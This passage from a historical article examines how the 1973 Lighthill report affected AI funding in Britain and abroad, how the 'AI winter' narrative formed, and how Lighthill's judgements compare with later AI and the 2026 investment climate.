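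Williams and colleagues nevertheless call the years after the report a "lean time" for British AI, and note that by 1979 the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff. Howe says that Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left the department in 1979 to join a theory group in computer science, so part of the shortage came from a move within the university. The count of four also leaves out Michie's separate unit.

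Grant figures would be better evidence than staff numbers or memories, but no published series of SRC grants for AI seems to cover the years before and after 1973. Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, gives only the council's total research grants for all subjects, starting in 1975–76. The total rose from £21.3 million in 1975–76 to £43.6 million in 1979–80. These amounts are not adjusted for the high inflation of the time and do not show whether AI's share rose or fell.

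In July 1979, a minister put the SRC's support for robotics research at about £750,000 and said in a separate answer that the council regularly assessed its support for AI (Hansard, 1979). The SRC was therefore funding some research in both areas six years after the report. But much of the robotics work may have been factory automation, which Lighthill had favoured, so the figure is not evidence that robot-building in his sense had recovered.

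The surviving evidence does not establish the claim, sometimes made in textbooks, that the British government responded to Lighthill by ending support for AI in all but two universities. Lighthill's published report names no universities to cut, and Howe's history describes a loss of confidence and a local reorganisation but does not mention a national order. Bushell identifies Edinburgh and Sussex as the two main centres of British AI before the report appeared, so the textbook claim may partly reflect how concentrated the field already was.

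### The Alvey programme

British policy changed again in the early 1980s. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to tasks such as diagnosing faults, had started to come into practical use, and Japan had announced a large national programme in advanced computing. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed AI research in Britain and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill had listed both among the people whose work or comments he had used for his report.

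Renewed support for AI did not necessarily mean Lighthill had been wrong. Someone could reasonably think general-purpose robots were a poor investment in 1973 and expert systems a good one ten years later.

In 1983 the government launched Alvey, a £350 million information technology programme built around joint projects between British companies and universities. Edinburgh's AI department used the programme to grow from four academic staff to fifteen. Lighthill approved of Alvey, which is unsurprising given how closely it tied research to industry.

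Michie thought the new programme still suffered from Lighthill's influence. Its officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and coined "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. Michie suggested that the new name let them pay for adventurous software research without appearing to revive the bridge that Lighthill had discredited. Planning and logic programming could pass as ordinary computing, but machine learning was harder to present that way. If he was right, the report affected which kinds of AI could get funding even after total funding had recovered. However, Michie was a party to the dispute, and he inferred the officials' motives from their choice of words.

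### Was there a winter abroad?

Some British researchers believed that the report did damage well beyond Britain. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes a talk about his memories of the period, Bundy (2019) says that the report drastically reduced AI funding worldwide. Howe writes more cautiously that the academic establishment lost confidence in AI in Britain and, to a lesser extent, in the United States. Accounts of a first AI winter usually date it from 1974 to 1980 and say that Lighthill prompted funders in other countries to ask harder questions.

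American AI was vulnerable to a change of mood among officials. Most of its money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. ARPA gave most of this money to MIT and Stanford without holding a formal competition or requiring specific results. The researchers needed large, expensive computers and had few commercial products that might attract other sponsors. A single critical report had also done serious harm before, when American funding for machine translation dried up after a 1966 review.

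However, American military research funding tightened for separate reasons. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the armed forces had too much power over university research, so Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the best-known restriction of this kind, the Mansfield Amendment, dates from 1969, before Flowers wrote to Lighthill. In either case, Congress was reacting to the war, not to Lighthill's report. Officials at the agency, which became DARPA (with a D for "Defense"), then asked for a more direct military justification and attached more conditions to their grants.

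Haigh also doubts that the field as a whole went through a winter, because membership kept growing in SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before the report and 23 per cent a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also attracting a rising share of computer scientists. By the end of that period, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

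These figures are strong evidence that people were not abandoning AI in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about research funding. Someone could join SIGART out of curiosity, without a grant or even a job in AI, and the group's bulletin later described part of the field as a "diffuse set" of people in other areas who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could therefore triple while total funding fell, or while the same amount of money was spread over many more people. Haigh's other measure, the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books, rose steadily through the 1970s, but it has a similar weakness because critics of the field use the phrase too.

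The spread of AI to more universities may explain why the leading researchers remembered the decade so differently. ARPA's large, informal contracts had gone to only a few laboratories, which were also the most prominent in the field, so those laboratories had the most to lose when the rules changed. At the main international AI conference of 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, six of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two. Researchers like these gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, and Haigh thinks their experience shaped how the whole field remembered the period. A researcher at a smaller university who had never had an ARPA contract would have had much less reason to notice a winter.

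Haigh's evidence does not establish how much money the leading American laboratories lost. To connect any loss to Lighthill, a historian would need to find American officials citing his report when they cut or refused a grant. Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory led to a collapse of funding in other countries.

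## How the report became the standard example of AI hype and backlash

AI researchers began to talk about an "AI winter" in about 1984, eleven years after the SRC published Lighthill's report. They meant a collapse they feared was coming. Writers only later applied the phrase to the 1970s.

### The 1984 panel

AI was booming in 1984. Startups were selling expert systems, large companies were setting up AI groups, and DARPA had begun a big programme in military computing. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. In it he describes a worst case, which he did not think very likely, in which five years later the military programme has collapsed, every startup has failed and researchers are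 renaming their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Many of the new corporate AI groups consisted of people with little training in the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, the main source of research money. Schank also recalled that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and admitted that the colleague was right.

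Other panellists doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed a successful expert system, argued that customers who expected too much but still got something useful would become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA pointed out that military computing projects of every kind ran late and over budget, and that the government kept buying them because enough succeeded.

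None of the panellists mentioned Lighthill in their opening statements. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State did consider a historical precedent, machine translation, but he rejected the comparison because he thought AI now had a broader base of ideas. Lighthill's report does not seem to have been the standard warning about AI hype yet, at least for these American researchers.

By the end of the 1980s, something close to Drew McDermott's worst case had happened, and writers later called the troubles of the 1970s a "winter" as well. Lighthill's report was convenient to cite as the cause of the earlier winter because it came out at the right time and contained plenty of quotable criticism.

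In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, wrote that the Lighthill report had a much stronger effect than its literal meaning justified, particularly on the great majority who had not read it. Lam had once served on a jury and a government research board at the same time, and noticed that both groups, when unsure, were grateful for any member with a strong opinion. He thought the general belief that Lighthill was against AI had similarly tipped undecided committees. This explanation is plausible, but Lam offered it as an analogy, not as evidence of what happened in any particular SRC meeting.

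### Lighthill in arguments about the next winter

Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, argued that the field could escape another collapse if researchers acted at once. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes the three causes Hendler gave for the 1980s winter. The American government cut AI funding in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because projects already approved continued to completion. AI researchers then "disowned" expert systems, although these were succeeding in industry. Meanwhile, computers became so cheap that they upset the balance of power within research.

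Hendler explained the American cuts by quoting Lighthill's statement that no part of the field had produced the major impact once promised. The quotation records a British critic's opinion and is not good evidence of why American officials acted. Congress's restrictions on military research are a better documented reason. The delay Hendler proposed between the cuts and their full effect is also hard to reconcile with DARPA's large-scale return to AI in 1983, when the cuts should have been having that effect.

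In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) makes the stronger claim that Lighthill's report and a study for the US Defense Department led to sharp funding cuts in Britain and the US. She also quotes Drew McDermott's worst case as a warning about a cyclical pattern, but leaves out his remark that he thought it unlikely. She expects the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. Her main argument is that people misjudge AI because of mistaken intuitions, such as the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She could be right about that even if Lighthill had no influence in America.

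Some writers get the report wrong. In *A Brief History of AI*, a 2022 paper on how to prevent another winter, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues claim that Lighthill's report and the 1966 American report on machine translation mainly targeted artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. In fact, Lighthill mainly targeted robots and general problem-solving programs, and he was fairly positive about simulating networks of nerve cells.

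Sceptics have also overstated the report's conclusions. In *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, Meyer (2018) claims that Lighthill refuted AI as a whole and that his arguments still apply to modern neural networks. But Lighthill expected automation and computer models of the nervous system to make progress. Much of Meyer's case also relies on views about logic that Meyer believes Lighthill held but did not state. Meyer predicted that the combinatorial explosion would allow more and more of the best chess players to beat computers. Instead, chess programs have remained far stronger than every human player.

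Wilson draws a more modest lesson, advising researchers who study language processing to set realistic expectations when they talk to journalists. This is sensible advice whatever caused the American cuts, because modest claims would hurt researchers much less than a sudden collapse of public interest. Wilson also concedes that it is difficult to tell whether Hendler's three conditions exist today.

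### Testing the pattern

In the usual story, researchers make inflated promises, the results disappoint, a critical report appears, and funders cut the money. The history of machine translation fits this story well. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers called it a robot brain, and the American government, which wanted to read Soviet documents, paid for more research. Ten years later, officials worried about slow progress set up a committee of seven scientists, which concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government, which had spent about $20 million, then cut funding drastically.

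The committee criticized inflated promises, but it could also compare machine translation with human translators who were already doing the same job, so its verdict was partly a judgement about value for money. It also recommended basic research in computational linguistics and work on tools to help human translators. Lighthill, by contrast, was most doubtful about the research that its defenders called basic.

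Popular writers still treat this episode as an AI winter in its own right. The headline of Stokel-Walker (2026), *This book reveals how an AI winter, caused by poor machine translation*, says the winter "nearly killed the technology". Accounts therefore differ on which report caused the first winter and even on the decade it began.

The bust of the late 1980s fits the pattern less well. To build an expert system, engineers interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and tested the rules on known cases. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how to configure orders for the computer manufacturer DEC. It started with 480 rules, and by DEC's account, XCON and a similar program were soon saving the company over $40 million a year. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, explains why other companies struggled to repeat this success. They had bought software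 to replace scarce experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC itself had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs. At the end of that year, DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle. Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing results and wider budget cuts, and mentions no counterpart to Lighthill's report. Yet this slump was much deeper than any he finds in the 1970s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. So AI's worst winter came without a famous critical report, whereas the number of people interested in the field had kept growing after Lighthill's.

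Inflated promises do not always lead to a bust. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold and disputed ideas, and both were sold by startups with close ties to universities. But databases became a standard part of corporate computing, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. The difference seems to have been that customers could use databases without continually paying for rare skills.

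### What research on the hype cycle has found

The hype cycle, introduced in 1995 by the technology consultancy Gartner, is a more general version of the same story, with a recovery at the end. Expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover as people learn what the technology is good for. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) applied this curve to the expert-systems boom.

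Researchers disagree about how often technologies follow the hype cycle. A 2020 analysis of 151 emerging technologies, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), found that most went through all the stages. But *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) checked the model against Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. The Economist's *Free exchange* also used Gartner's data and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If recovery means widespread adoption, its two estimates imply that about half of the technologies entered the trough.

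Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that users of Gartner's hype cycle disagree on whether the curve represents expectations or visibility, and that most of the small academic literature only tries to confirm that hype cycles exist. Gartner also places technologies on a curve it has already drawn, so its placements are weak evidence that the curve is right. The model therefore gives little reason to expect either a crash or a recovery in any particular case.

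### How well Lighthill judged AI

Lighthill's verdicts on the AI of 1972 have mostly held up. Even SHRDLU, the program that impressed him, was weaker than it looked. According to Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program was never reliable even in its world of toy blocks.

In 1990, Lam checked Lighthill's verdicts one by one and thought Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Assessments of the report changed considerably over the following decades.

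| Task | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam in 1990 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Good progress despite surprising difficulty | Scanning software on sale, though people had to correct errors | Routine |
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mostly still true, except for checking signatures | Neural networks were reading bank cheques by the late 1990s |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Money "wholly wasted" | No system for continuous speech on the market | Dictation software went on sale in 1997 |
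| Translation | Poor prospects for a versatile commercial program | Several commercial systems, with people editing the results | Neural networks greatly improved quality from 2016 |

Lighthill's main forecast was also right. General-purpose machine intelligence did not arrive by 2000, and the scientists he quoted who expected it to arrive in the 1980s were wrong. Lam acknowledged the objection that the report may have fulfilled its own predictions by discouraging research. That could explain slow progress in Britain, but the United States and Japan both spent heavily on AI in the 1980s without building a general-purpose machine.

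His forecast that AI would split up was only partly right. AI was still a recognized subject in 1991, when the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. But many researchers worked under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Mitchell recalls that when she received her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in her job applications.

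Lighthill's biggest mistake was about learning. He had assumed that people must supply the knowledge in a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, still used a great deal of human knowledge, along with very fast search. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to play better than the best conventional program. It played against itself and used the results to adjust a neural network. The network learned both to score positions, which Lighthill had considered the human contribution, and to choose which moves to examine, which McCarthy had considered even more important. This let AlphaZero outplay the conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

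Neural networks also weaken Lighthill's case for separating automation from the study of the brain. Lighthill had expected psychology and biology to gain more than computing, but Lam noticed in 1990 that computer scientists had started to borrow ideas from models of the nervous system. Modern networks resemble the brain only loosely, but they grew out of an idea in category C (models of the nervous system) and have become some of the most successful methods in category A (automation).

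### Comparisons with AI in 2026

Lighthill declined to look beyond 2000, so current systems cannot prove his forecast right or wrong, but they are a test of his reasons for it, especially his view that a program succeeds only in the domain whose knowledge people have built into it. Large language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, can translate, write computer programs and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. Engineers trained them on enormous collections of text instead of writing separate rules for each task. People wrote most of that text, so much of the knowledge is still human, but nobody had to select and organise it for each task, as DENDRAL's makers did for chemistry. The models are much closer than DENDRAL to the generality that Lighthill thought remote.

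People who cite Lighthill against AI companies are right that some have overpromised. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road within about a year, but Tesla did not. Sceptics have made the opposite mistake by treating current failures as lasting limits. Dixon (2020) wrote that nothing even close to surpassing human intelligence was coming, less than seven years before AI began to settle major open problems in mathematics.

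A better reason for caution is that useful technology can still disappoint the companies that buy it, as expert systems did. Quagliotto's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* describes a technology executive whose corporate clients kept telling him they were frustrated and could not understand why generative AI was taking so long. But Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* cites research suggesting the trough may be shallower than many expected.

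AI's funding has changed even more than its technology. In 1973 British researchers relied heavily on one research council, and the leading American laboratories on one defence agency, so a few officials could seriously damage the field. Today's leading AI companies rely mainly on paying customers and private capital. They and others buy so much computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). A critical report to a government would not by itself cut off this money.

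However, AI companies now depend on investors and lenders. Croucher cites forecasts that the largest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital investment by 2030. In 2026, most of the big American cloud providers spent more on AI than the cash their operations brought in, and they increasingly borrowed to cover the difference. In November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 10 per cent in a week. A 5.28 per cent drop on the Friday wiped out its gains for the year, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nam (2026), in *The AI boom had a really bad week*, reported that the losses had raised serious concerns about the financial system and the wider economy.

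Croucher thinks the crash reflects doubts about how companies finance AI, not about whether it works. Some evidence supports this, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year and interest rates were high. But a shortage of capital could still slow research, because training advanced models takes enormous computing power. AI funding could therefore fall sharply without the technical disappointment that the usual story about Lighthill depends on.
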